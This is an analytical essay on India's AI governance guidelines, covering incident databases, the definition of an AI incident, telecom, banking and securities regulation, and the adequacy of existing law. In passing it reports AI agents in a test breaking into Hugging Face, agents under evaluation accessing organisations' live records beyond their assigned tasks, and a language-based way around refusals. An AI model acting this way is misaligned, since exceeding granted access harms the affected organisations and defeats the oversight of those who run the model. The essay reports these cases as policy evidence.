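Suppose voice-cloning scams cost Indians 1 billion rupees a year, and AI control of a power grid has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs 500 billion rupees. The expected cost of the blackout is 2.5 billion rupees a year, two and a half times that of the scams. Yet there is a 95% chance (0.995^10) of no blackout in ten years. A regulator who relied on the record of those ten years would probably rank the scams as a serious problem and the grid as harmless.

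The committee partly addressed future risks by recommending research on them, simulation exercises and "horizon-scanning", which means looking for early signs of new problems. It wanted regular monitoring and human control of critical systems in the meantime, and new laws in the long term if new risks required them. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is supposed to contribute forecasts.

The committee did not explain how a simulation should affect the classification. If engineers show in a test that false meter readings can black out a city, a strict reading would not count the result as empirical evidence of harm, because nobody has been harmed. A more sensible reading would accept tests and near misses as evidence, and give more weight to a result when the possible damage is severe or hard to reverse. Without such a rule, the foresight work could produce good reports that do not affect which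 systems need safeguards.

Waiting for later laws is also risky because evidence can emerge faster than Parliament acts. In November 2025, the committee's concern that AI systems might secretly coordinate with each other was largely speculative. By September 2026, Ravindran and Joshi had described a test in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI company got a full picture of what had happened only after about two months, and with the help of Hugging Face's own disclosure.

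### The national incident database

The committee's main source of evidence would be a national database of AI incidents. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies would run local databases, all using the same format, and a central system would collect data from them. If a hospital and a bank both recorded which language model their software was built on, for example, an analyst could discover that one fault in that model had caused both a wrong diagnosis and a wrong credit decision.

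Companies would report their own incidents confidentially and "without the threat of penalties", and individuals could also report incidents. Analysts would look for patterns, and policymakers would use the results to revise the risk classification and strengthen oversight. The committee also wanted the database to hold classified intelligence on cyberattacks and disinformation, which would have to be kept strictly separate from the ordinary reports.

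Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, with some protection from penalties. This gives a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway a reason to report it, and the airport can then repaint its markings before another pilot makes the same mistake.

Voluntary reports are a poor basis for comparing risks, though. If hospitals report every error and lenders report almost none, hospitals will look more dangerous. A classification based on these counts would penalise sectors that report honestly, even if the database itself imposed no penalties. Tech Policy Press calls for mandatory reporting and a public database. The committee did not say whether the public would have access.

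Ravindran now also favours mandatory reporting, which goes further than his committee's text. Mandatory reporting is compatible with protection from penalties, because a regulator could fine companies that hide faults and waive the fine for those that report them promptly.

### What counts as an incident?

The guidelines define an AI incident in two ways. The chapter on risk quotes the OECD's definition, under which an AI system's development, use or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to "a specific harm". The glossary's wider definition covers any event in which a system malfunctions, acts unpredictably or has unintended effects, if this could harm someone or infringe their legal rights.

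A hospital's AI assistant might draft a prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week, and write "daily". Taking it daily can be fatal. If a pharmacist notices and corrects the prescription, the patient comes to no harm, and the error is a near miss.

This is an incident under the glossary's definition, because the assistant malfunctioned and could have killed someone, but not under the OECD's. If fifty hospitals use the same assistant, a database that follows the glossary could be used to warn the other forty-nine the next day, while one that follows the OECD definition would record nothing until a pharmacist missed the error. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, but the committee did not quote it.

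The glossary's definition also has a gap, because it covers only cases in which the system goes wrong in some way. A fraudster's voice-cloning tool may work exactly as its maker intended. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the front page of an international collection, features another such case, number 1,697, in which a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The glossary's definition would probably exclude both cases, although malicious use comes first in the committee's list of risks. The OECD definition covers them because it includes harm from the *use* of AI.

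The best definition would combine the two and cover any use or malfunction of AI that causes harm or plausibly could. Mondaq's *Marking the beginning India's first step towards AI regulation* interprets the proposal similarly, as covering cases where AI "causes or is likely to cause harm". But "likely" would exclude the prescription if pharmacists catch most such errors.

A 2026 case in India tested these definitions. An entry of 15 October in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, describes AI agents that reached the live systems of Indian organisations while the agents' developers were evaluating them. The agents read business records, including personal data, using passwords and other credentials that the organisations had left exposed. The case easily fits the glossary's definition, since the agents exceeded their assigned tasks and may have violated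 legal rights. It is less clear whether merely reading a confidential file is a "specific harm" of the kind the OECD lists.

None of the organisations had noticed the access, and they learned of it only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and voluntarily told CERT-In. India already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In within six hours, but they cannot report incidents they have not detected. An effective duty to report would therefore also have to cover AI model developers, including foreign ones.

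An attack could also be over before the six-hour deadline. In a separate campaign, criminals used openly available AI agents to attack Indian organisations for money. According to CERT-In, the agents cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage from days to a few hours. The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses, so basic security would have helped more than a new kind of AI safeguard.

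### What exists so far

The national AI incident database does not appear to have opened by late 2026. The Principal Scientific Adviser proposed it again in a white paper in January 2026, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). It could build on at least two designs. CeRAI, a responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, has published a framework for India that includes an authority to run the database. TEC, the telecoms engineering centre, has drafted a reporting standard that favours learning over penalties, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

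AISI is also supposed to test AI systems, but it appears not to have published a test of any named model. The clearest output of the government's safety programme is research funding, some of which predates the institute. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, the government listed projects on topics such as machine unlearning, reducing bias, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. These projects could give AISI useful tools, but they do not show whether a particular product, such as a chatbot a hospital wants to buy, is safe.

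Several people have complained about the lack of testing. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a shortage of Indian benchmarks, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Business Standard, 2026). An opinion article that month was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026), although the guidelines had described AISI as "recently established" eleven months earlier. Ravindran and Joshi praise the guidelines but want experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

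Foreign institutes' tests can only partly fill the gap. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an AI testing company and so has an interest in the matter, told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that tests for India must account for language, regional accents, caste and religion. A model that refuses in English to explain how to make a bomb might explain it in Odia. AISI could start by running existing safety tests in Indian languages and publishing the results, which would require no new legal powers.

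### Why smaller models use less energy

A language model's parameters are the internal numbers it uses to calculate an answer. In a standard design, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it writes, so a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations each time, and one with 405 billion performs about 810 billion. The larger model also moves far more data in and out of memory and usually needs several chips.

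In May 2025 MIT Technology Review, working with academic researchers, published measurements of the energy used by Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. The total is twice the energy the chips used, to allow for cooling and other equipment.

| Model | Chips only, per answer | Estimated total, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 57 joules | 114 joules |
| 405 billion parameters | 3,353 joules | 6,706 joules |

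The larger model had about 51 times as many parameters and used about 59 times as much energy. Using it for a service that only gives farmers tomorrow's weather forecast in Marathi would be wasteful.

A model's energy use depends on more than its size. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each word, so their total size overstates their energy use. A small model that writes long reasoning before it answers may lose much of its energy advantage. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a median text request to its Gemini app had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules). Better software and hardware can evidently save as much energy as switching to a smaller model.

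A model can also be too small for the job. If the prescription assistant makes twice as many dangerous errors after the hospital switches to a lightweight version, the electricity saved does not justify the switch. The sutra encourages smaller models without saying that they must first be good enough, though its demand for safeguards implies it.

### Lightweight models and 100,000 GPUs

The government is expanding its supply of computing power. The explainer, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, reported more than 38,000 subsidised GPUs (the chips that run most AI) in February 2026, with a target of 100,000. The November text describes a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs, then under construction, for "sovereign and strategic applications".

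A typical high-end GPU draws about 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling double that, a rough estimate is 53 megawatts for 38,000 GPUs and 140 megawatts for 100,000. Running all 100,000 at full power for a year would take about 1.2 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the roughly 1,800 that India generates a year.

Private data centres need much more power than the government's 100,000 GPUs. India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, which would use around 0.7% of the country's electricity if it ran at full power all year. Industry forecasts for 2030 are 8 gigawatts or more. Google alone plans a campus of about a gigawatt in Visakhapatnam, seven times what those GPUs need.

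Water figures are less reliable. A widely quoted forecast put the water use of India's data centres at 150 billion litres in 2025 and 358 billion in 2030. Even if every data centre ran at full power, the first figure would imply more than 11 litres per kilowatt-hour, several times what cooling normally takes. It probably includes water used by power stations, or is too high. National totals also don't show local shortages. Chennai, one of the main data-centre cities, nearly ran out of water in 2019. A facility that uses a trivial share of India's water could still compete with its neighbours for well water.

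The two policies are compatible up to a point. The sutra encourages using fewer resources for each task but sets no limit on the total. Developers also need GPUs to train lightweight models, and they often train a small model on a large model's answers. Once trained, the small model may run on a cheap computer in a village clinic.

Small Indian models could also make the country more resilient. Two of the 257 AI models on sale worldwide in August 2026 were Indian, and India relied on American and Chinese models for nearly all its AI work (Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian*, 2026). If a foreign government cut off access to those models, much of that work would stop. In November, two startups backed by the IndiaAI Mission released models that can run without an internet connection (Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*, 2026). The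 government may ask sectors such as defence to favour domestic models (Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). But Business Today's headline also called Indian AI the world's weakest, so a forced switch could make some systems less safe.

The subsidy works against the sutra because developers who pay less for computing power have less reason to economise on it. Cheaper answers may also lead people to ask many more questions, so total energy use can rise even if each answer uses less energy.

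The committee's recommendations and action plan do not cover energy, water or lightweight models. The IndiaAI Mission could fill the gap by attaching conditions to the GPUs it lends. It could require developers to report their energy use, and ask anyone who wants to train a very large model to show that a smaller one would not do the job. Data centres could publish their electricity and water use by site, which would let a city like Chennai judge whether it can supply another one.

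## How sector regulators turn the principles into duties

The seven sutras carry no penalties of their own, but sector regulators can penalize the companies they supervise. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) can fine a phone company, the RBI can restrict what a bank does, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the stock market, can suspend a broker. Because the drafting committee left most enforcement to such bodies, the sutras will matter mainly where sector regulators write them into their own rules.

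The clearest test so far is in telecoms, where TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in networks and services on 30 October 2026 and took comments until 27 November. According to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), the draft is officially meant to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in the sector. Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026) describes the draft as based on the seven principles.

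The Department of Telecommunications asked TRAI for advice on AI in 2019, and TRAI (2023) recommended legally binding obligations for high-risk uses of AI and an independent statutory authority. The government did not create the authority. Reliance Jio Infocomm, or RJIL (2022), the country's largest mobile operator, had urged TRAI to make no recommendations until India had an advisory body on AI and agreed principles. That objection is weaker now that the principles exist. The 2026 draft is also much narrower than the 2023 plan, since it covers one industry and relies on a regulator that already supervises it.

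### What TRAI's draft would require

The draft covers licensed telecom companies and others authorised to build or run networks, if they use AI or plan to. The fullest public account is EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). An operator that wanted to introduce a new AI system would go through roughly these steps:

1. The operator's board, or an equivalent body, approves an internal AI policy. The operator reviews the policy at least once each financial year.
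2. Under that policy, the operator classifies the system as high, medium or low risk. It considers the system's importance to the network, its effect on finances and operations, and its possible effect on consumers.
3. The operator assesses the system before using or modifying it. According to Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, this includes checking that the system works correctly and reliably and gives fair results.
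4. A designated officer approves the system.
5. Once it is running, employees monitor it and intervene if it makes wrong decisions. An AI Governance and Safety Committee, led by a senior executive, reviews the operator's AI systems at least once a year.
6. The operator records and investigates every AI incident, and reports the serious ones to TRAI.

The operator's own officer would give the approval in step 4, and TRAI would not have to approve anything, although the step resembles the kind of requirement that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* advise regulators to avoid. The operator could launch a system the day the officer signed the form, which is much faster than waiting for a regulator. But the officer may find it hard to refuse a profitable system that her employer has already paid for.

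Operators would also classify their own systems, which gives them a reason to choose the lowest class they can defend. Kumar suggests that software managing network traffic could be high risk, because a wrong decision could disrupt service across an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might rank lower. The chatbot has no effect on the network, but it could seriously affect a customer if it tells her that she has no right to a refund. An operator that averaged the three factors would probably call the chatbot low risk, so it would be safer to classify each system by its most serious effect.

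It is unclear how much work a low-risk classification would save an operator, since every system would still need an assessment and an officer's approval. If a tool that summarises meetings needs the same paperwork as a system that controls traffic, the committee may spend too much of its time on low-risk systems.

### AI bought from vendors

Telecom operators would answer for the results of their AI systems, whether they built or bought them. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) describes operators as "directly answerable" for anything that goes wrong. This could well be the most important duty in the draft, because operators buy much of their equipment from companies such as Nokia and Ericsson, which are building AI into it.

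TRAI has followed the RBI committee in holding the deployer accountable, instead of having deployers and developers share accountability as the drafting committee wanted. This is simpler for customers and for TRAI, which has power over operators but much less over a foreign software company. An operator that had to pay for a vendor's mistake could try to recover the money under their contract.

However, the operator may be unable to find the fault. Suppose a vendor updates the software that allocates capacity between mobile towers, and the new version gives rural towers too little at night. The operator can measure the dropped connections, but only the vendor can inspect the model. The draft's requirement to reassess a modified system would help if the vendor has to announce its updates, so operators would need to include that obligation in their contracts. Jio can probably insist on such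 a term, but a small internet provider may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Which sutras gain a duty?

The table matches each duty to the sutra it seems to serve best. The matching is an interpretation, and some duties serve more than one sutra.

| Duty in TRAI's draft | Main sutra | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Board-approved AI policy | Accountability | What happens if the policy is poor |
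| Governance and safety committee | Accountability | Whether anyone from outside the company sits on it |
| Classification by risk | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Which duties a low-risk system escapes |
| Assessments before use or modification | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | What counts as passing |
| Check for fair results | Fairness and Equity | Which measure of fairness to use |
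| Approval by a designated officer | Accountability | How independent the officer is |
| Human oversight | People First | When a person must step in |
| Secure and lawful handling of data | None | How much it adds to data protection law |
| Incident records and reports | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Severity criteria and deadlines |
| Complaints and a database of harm to users | Accountability | Whether the public can see it |
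| Responsibility for vendors' AI | Accountability | How the operator gets information from the vendor |

The draft would strengthen accountability the most, because it would give TRAI a board, a committee and an officer to question. It would also create duties under People First and safety that an inspector could check, at least in part, for example by asking an employee to override a system. The fairness duty is weak because the draft, like the sutra, does not seem to specify a measure of fairness.

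The draft does not appear to turn Understandable by Design into a duty towards customers. An operator would have to document its systems for its own board and for TRAI, but the draft does not seem to require it to explain a decision to the person affected. The draft also creates no duty for Sustainability, although mobile networks use a lot of electricity and operators already use AI to reduce it. The lack of separate duties for Trust and Innovation over Restraint is less surprising, since Trust is an outcome and Innovation over Restraint is an instruction to regulators.

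Privacy is not one of the sutras, but TRAI evidently thought telecom companies needed a duty to protect it by handling data securely and lawfully.

### A wrongly blocked number

If a caterer rings two hundred customers in the week before Diwali, her telecom operator's fraud detector might wrongly flag her as a scammer and block her number. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, warned an industry audience about this kind of mistake in September. He said that systems which classify people by risk need suitable thresholds, safeguards and review, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He also wanted operators to log decisions and be able to override wrong ones quickly.

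The threshold matters more than it might seem, because scammers are rare. Say the operator has 300 million customers, of whom 300,000 are scammers. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Setting | Scammers caught | Honest customers blocked | Share of blocked customers who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of scammers, blocks 1 in 1,000 honest customers | 270,000 | About 300,000 | 53% |
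| Catches 70% of scammers, blocks 1 in 10,000 honest customers | 210,000 | About 30,000 | 12% |

Most of the people the first setting blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it blocks only 0.1% of honest customers. The second setting blocks about 270,000 fewer honest customers but leaves another 60,000 scammers free to call. The draft doesn't specify which setting an operator should choose, but it requires someone to assess the detector before use. A good assessment would count both the honest customers blocked and the scammers missed.

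Human oversight would help the caterer only if it came in time. No operator could review 570,000 blocks individually beforehand, but it could send a warning first, or limit a suspicious number to a few calls an hour until someone had looked at it. Either would do less damage to a business than cutting it off in its busiest week.

She would also need to complain. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports that operators would have to cover complaints in their AI policy and keep centralised databases of AI incidents and of complaints about harm from AI. EconoTimes describes one central database for each purpose, which could mean that the whole industry would share them. Only a shared database would be likely to show that the same vendor's detector is blocking caterers on three networks.

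TRAI would sort incidents into four levels (critical, high, moderate and low), and operators would have to report those rated critical or high. It has not yet defined the levels or set deadlines. Blocking one caterer would presumably count as a low-level incident. An operator could therefore record 300,000 minor incidents and report none of them, unless TRAI counts faults instead of incidents.

### Would the final text be binding?

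The draft is not yet binding, and TRAI has set no date for a final version. The label "guidelines" leaves open whether the final text will be binding, and it is unclear which legal power TRAI would use to make it so.

Under the TRAI Act of 1997, TRAI can make regulations (section 36). It can also issue directions to operators on matters such as service quality and licence compliance (section 13), and an operator that disobeys a direction can be fined. The government could also write the duties into the terms on which it authorises companies to run networks. Without one of these steps, TRAI's text would have much the same weight as the national guidelines, although a company may well take more notice of advice from the body that inspects it.

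Even a regulation can fail in court. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a TRAI regulation that made operators compensate customers for dropped calls, partly because operators would have had to pay even when they were not at fault. An operator might make a similar argument about a fault hidden in a vendor's model, but it would be weaker because the operator chose the vendor and could have tested the model.

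TRAI does make binding rules. On 2 November, three days after publishing the AI draft, it amended its customer complaint regulations to require complaint centres to operate around the clock instead of 16 hours a day. Operators may use people, automated systems, AI agents or a mixture, with appropriate human oversight of the technology, according to IANS's *TRAI revamps telecom complaint redressal system with enhanced customer support, stricter oversight* (2026). Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026) gives the mistaken impression that they must use AI.

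Human support has to be available for 16 hours a day. A customer who calls at three in the morning may still reach only a machine, but nobody had to answer at that hour before the rule either. The 16-hour requirement is more precise than anything in the People First sutra, because anyone can call and check whether a person answers.

Telecom operators face modest fines for handling complaints badly, up to 2 million rupees per quarter in each service area, according to Business Standard's *Trai tightens telecom complaint redressal rules, caps fines at ₹20 lakh* (2026). An operator that incurred the maximum in all 22 of India's service areas for a full year would pay 176 million rupees, which is less than 0.02% of Jio's annual revenue of more than 1 trillion rupees. A rule on AI incidents with penalties on this scale would work mainly through embarrassment and the threat of closer inspection.

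### The response to the draft

The big operators' comments on the draft do not appear to be public yet. Early commentary is mostly about cost. EconoTimes pointed out that TRAI did not estimate the cost of compliance. Baburajan (2026), a trade journalist, predicts in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* that operators might have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and training, but gives no figures.

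Compliance would probably be harder for small providers. Jio and Airtel already have large compliance departments, whereas a regional internet provider that uses one AI tool to predict faults would still need a board-approved policy, a committee and a designated officer. TRAI could exempt the smallest providers, as it does in its complaint regulations, which apply to internet providers with more than 10,000 subscribers. But a small provider that buys the same risky system as Jio should still have to report serious incidents.

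### Banking

The sutras began in finance, where the RBI's FREE-AI report made 26 recommendations, half to encourage innovation and half to limit risk. At least five have a close counterpart in TRAI's draft: a board-approved AI policy, governance of AI systems throughout their life, a risk check before new products launch, consumer protection, and incident reporting. The report went further than the draft on some points, recommending that banks also attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses, have them audited, and disclose their use of AI to the public.

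These remain recommendations until the RBI acts on them, and it is unclear how many of the 26 it has turned into directions or drafts. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949 lets the RBI issue binding directions to banks, so it does not have TRAI's problem with legal powers. Banks already have some equivalent duties under older rules. Since 2023, the RBI's rules on IT outsourcing have made a bank and its board responsible for work they hand to a supplier, which would include running a credit model. In August 2024, a year before the FREE-AI report, the RBI also published a draft on credit models that called for a board-approved policy and for validation before use.

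The RBI could therefore act against a bank with a faulty model even if it never mentions a sutra. This helps customers, but it makes the effect of the principles hard to measure, because a fine for an untested credit model, for example, might have nothing to do with the FREE-AI report.

### Securities markets

In February 2025, before either list of sutras existed, SEBI amended its rules for market intermediaries to make any firm it regulates solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, including tools from outside suppliers. That responsibility covers the security of investors' data, the output the firm relies on, and compliance with the law. The amendment is already binding, unlike the vendor rule in TRAI's draft.

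In June 2025 SEBI consulted on a fuller set of guidelines. It proposed that senior managers with technical knowledge oversee AI models. Firms would have to test the models separately before using them and monitor them afterwards. They would also have to tell clients about AI that directly affects them, such as a tool that recommends shares, and explain its purpose, risks, limitations and accuracy in language clients can understand. SEBI suggested lighter rules for internal uses, such as a broker's software for checking its own compliance. It is unclear how far SEBI has got with a final version.

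Under the lighter tier, a firm would know what it gains by keeping a tool internal, which TRAI's draft leaves open. But internal and external use can be hard to separate. For example, a broker's surveillance software could freeze a client's account by mistake even though it doesn't interact with clients.

### Where the regulators agree and differ

All three regulators put responsibility on the company that uses AI, even if another company built it. The drafting committee's idea of grading responsibility along the value chain has had little visible influence on them, probably because a regulator finds it easier to hold a licensed company responsible than to trace a fault through several suppliers. The regulators also agree that senior people should oversee AI and that companies should test it before use.

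They differ more on the other sutras:

| Sutra | TRAI | RBI committee | SEBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People First | Staff can intervene in AI systems; complaint centres offer human support for 16 hours a day | Humans can override AI; customers know when they are dealing with it | Senior managers oversee models |
| Fairness and Equity | Systems give fair results | Results are unbiased, and AI widens access to finance | Models do not favour some clients over others |
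| Understandable by Design | No clear duty to customers | Banks understand their systems and disclose their use | Clients learn the purpose, risks and accuracy of tools that affect them |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Networks keep working; operators report serious incidents | Banks can withstand failures and attacks, and report incidents | Firms test and monitor models |
| Legal status | Draft, apart from the complaint regulations | Recommendations | Consultation proposals, apart from the 2025 rule on responsibility |

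Some of this variation is sensible. A wrong share recommendation can cost an investor her savings, so she needs to know the tool's limits before she relies on it. A phone user hardly needs an explanation of how software balances traffic between towers, but she does need one when software blocks her number, so TRAI's silence on that is harder to justify.

The differences could also cause trouble for companies that operate in more than one sector. Airtel, for example, runs a mobile network and a payments bank. If the same fraud model blocked the caterer's phone number and froze her account, the phone company might record a minor incident for TRAI while the bank reported a serious one to the RBI, and each regulator would see only part of the problem. The drafting committee wanted both regulators to sit on the AI Governance Group, where it would be useful for them to agree on a common definition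 of a serious incident.

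## Whether voluntary principles and existing law are enough

The drafting committee decided in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the *India AI Governance Guidelines* seem to rely on four premises:

1. Existing statutes cover most of the harm that AI can do.
2. Regulators, police and courts will enforce those statutes in time.
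3. Companies will adopt voluntary measures if the government offers incentives.
4. Waiting for evidence of harm in India costs less than regulating early.

Existing law works fairly well against familiar harms such as fraud and impersonation. Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for relying on voluntary principles and existing law, although a new law alone would not fix it.

### Do existing laws cover most AI harms?

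The committee claimed only that existing laws could address "many" of the risks. This is easier to defend than "most", but it is a weaker reason not to pass a new law. An annex matches seven harms to statutes. The last column of the table below is a rough assessment that is not from the annex.

| Harm | Main laws listed | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video of a child | IT Act, criminal code, a 2012 child protection act | Finding whoever made it |
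| Impersonation with a deepfake | IT Act, criminal code | Getting it removed quickly |
| Training on personal data without consent | Data protection act, IT Act | Main duties start in May 2027 |
| Misleading advertising of an AI service | Consumer Protection Act | Small fines |
| Copyrighted material in AI output | Copyright Act | Courts have not settled how it applies |
| Market manipulation with trading algorithms | SEBI Act, Banking Regulation Act | Telling manipulation from ordinary fast trading |
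| Discrimination by hiring tools | Four statutes | No protection from religious bias by private employers |

The table in the annex has no row for market concentration or loss of control, although the committee listed both as risks. The committee called the table illustrative, and competition law already deals with dominant companies. Existing law is harder to apply to loss of control, because the IT Act punishes people who break into computers dishonestly or fraudulently, and an AI agent may break in without anyone having asked it to.

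Even Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, whose ministry issued the guidelines, said in June 2026 that India needed a new law. He argued that "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). The following month his deputy, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that the act is technology-neutral and applies to AI too (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Both can be right, because the act can apply to a chatbot without making clear who is responsible for what the chatbot writes.

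Existing law sometimes works very well. The Supreme Court did not need an AI law to deal with tribunal orders that relied on precedents AI had invented. According to Nadkarni's July column, it set aside two tribunals' orders for this reason on 2 July 2026. It also told the Bar Council to set up a committee on disciplinary rules for lawyers who cite such cases.

MeitY can create new duties by amending the IT Rules without a vote in Parliament, a drawback of relying on existing law that the committee did not discuss. When MeitY proposed further amendments in spring 2026, the Editors Guild of India called for their "unconditional withdrawal", and the digital rights group SFLC.in warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", according to Nadkarni's April column. Both groups were objecting to the draft rules, not the guidelines. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, had defended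 the February rules in an interview reposted by LexisNexis, saying that labelling was "a very minor requirement" and that people have a right to know what is artificial. This is a reasonable defence of labels, but it does not answer the complaint about censorship.

### Scans that reveal the sex of a foetus

The committee's example of a legal gap involves a 1994 law that bans prenatal sex selection. Some Indian families have aborted female foetuses because they wanted sons, and the 2011 census counted fewer than 920 girls for every 1,000 boys under seven. The law requires clinics that scan pregnant women to register and keep records, bars companies from selling ultrasound machines to unregistered buyers, and forbids anyone from telling the family the sex of the foetus "by words, signs or in any other manner".

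Suppose a pregnant woman has a routine scan at a registered clinic, and the doctor says nothing about the fetus's sex. Her brother-in-law uploads the image to a foreign website, where a model labels it "female". The clinic has obeyed the law. The website's owner has arguably broken it, but Indian police would struggle to reach them. If the brother-in-law ran an open model on his laptop instead, there would be no website owner to pursue. He would probably break the law by telling the family the result, but the police would be unlikely to find out.

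The wording of the law may therefore already cover much of this. The bigger problem is enforcement, which relies mainly on controlling clinics and machines that inspectors can visit. AI could move the illegal step into a family's home. An inaccurate model would be dangerous too, because the family might act on a wrong guess.

Parliament has updated this law before, for example when it extended the ban on advertising sex determination to the internet. It could now restrict software that infers the sex of a foetus, as it already restricts ultrasound machines, and require hospital scanning software to block that output. The blocking requirement would suit a techno-legal measure because the rule is clear and a computer can apply it, but it would not stop someone with an open model. The committee asked for a legal review, but no results appear to be public.

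### Do regulators and courts act in time?

Enforcement has been quickest in industries that already have a strong supervisor. In early June 2026, the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of cyber risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). On 24 June, it published draft principles for managing the risks of financial models, including AI that banks buy from other companies. Nadkarni called the draft a decisive step.

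Consumer protection looks weaker. The same month, the consumer authority fined PhysicsWallah, an online tutoring company, and McAfee's Indian arm for manipulative web design, but Nadkarni described the fines as "very nominal". These cases were not about AI, but a company that exaggerated its AI product's abilities would come under the same authority.

Victims of deepfakes often have to go to court. Victims in the news between April and August 2026 included the cabinet minister Nitin Gadkari, an MP and two film stars, who can afford better lawyers than most people. In Gadkari's case, Nadkarni reported, the Bombay High Court asked why platforms had no effective process for helping victims without a lawsuit. The IT Rules had already given platforms two hours to act on impersonation complaints. In Tamil Nadu, a High Court had to tell the police to promptly investigate the circulation of morphed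 images of a less famous woman.

Even the clearest law in the committee's table has not been enough. Child sexual abuse material is plainly illegal, and MeitY sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements containing it. Researchers later reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements still appeared on Meta's services after the first investigation.

According to PTI's *AI Regulation*, Krishnan defended relying on existing law by saying that India is already "a country with many laws", so he was inclined to avoid another unless it was absolutely necessary. He has a point, because the same police and courts would have to enforce a new AI law. It would improve enforcement only if it added something they lack, such as more staff, a right to inspect models or a cheap way for people to complain.

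A government that is weak at routine enforcement can also intervene heavy-handedly. In the summer of 2026, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its planned usernames should not lead to action under Section 79, which gives platforms immunity for users' posts. It also asked WhatsApp to hold the feature back in India. Some asked whether the ministry was using the threat of losing immunity as a system of prior approval. A law that specified when officials could stop a product might suit companies better than an old power that officials can interpret broadly.

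### Will companies volunteer?

Besides sandbox access, certificates and technical help, the committee wanted venture capital to go to companies that innovate responsibly. In its chapter on infrastructure, it also proposed tax rebates on "certified solutions" for small businesses. These could be more effective because they would give customers a financial reason to ask for a certificate. The committee did not say who would certify the products or what certification would require.

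Suppose two companies sell hiring software. One expects to pass a fairness audit and pays for one because a certificate would help its sales. The other suspects that its tool rejects too many women, so it doesn't volunteer. When audits are voluntary, the tool that needs one more is therefore less likely to get it.

In some markets, customers solve this problem by distrusting any product without a certificate. This works best when a bad product harms the customer, as an AI tool that misreads scans might harm a hospital. It works less well for hiring software, because the employer buys the tool but rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

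Voluntary promises have a discouraging record in the United States, where AI companies kept on average only a little over half of those they made to the White House. In June 2026 the Indian software association NASSCOM and a UN human rights project called for a move from principles to practical implementation, according to IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). Participants at their meeting discussed audits, impact assessments and complaints channels. Even the industry's association evidently thinks that principles are not enough, though it did not ask for a law.

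The committee answered that voluntary measures can change quickly as risks evolve and provide "the evidence base for binding rules". It cited a paper on self-regulation by one of its own members, Amlan Mohanty. The committee also wanted the evidence to be understandable to regulators and ordinary users. No such evidence appears to have been published, and without it regulators will struggle to decide which voluntary measures should become mandatory.

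### Is it cheaper to wait?

On the day of the launch, Krishnan said that regulation was not the priority but that the government "will not be found wanting" if the need arose, as the journalist Aashish Aryan reported. This is sensible if the government can act quickly once it sees a problem. Early rules can also be badly timed. That same month, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

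Suppose a new kind of AI fraud might appear next year. Rules adopted in advance would prevent it but cost companies 2 billion rupees a year. If the government starts writing rules only when the fraud appears, victims lose 1 billion rupees in the first year and twice as much each year after that, until the rules take effect.

| Time needed to make rules | Cost of already having rules | Losses if the fraud appears and there are no rules | Early rules are cheaper if the chance of fraud is above |
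|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 billion rupees | 1 billion rupees | Never |
| 4 years | 8 billion rupees | 15 billion rupees | 53% |
| 6 years | 12 billion rupees | 63 billion rupees | 19% |

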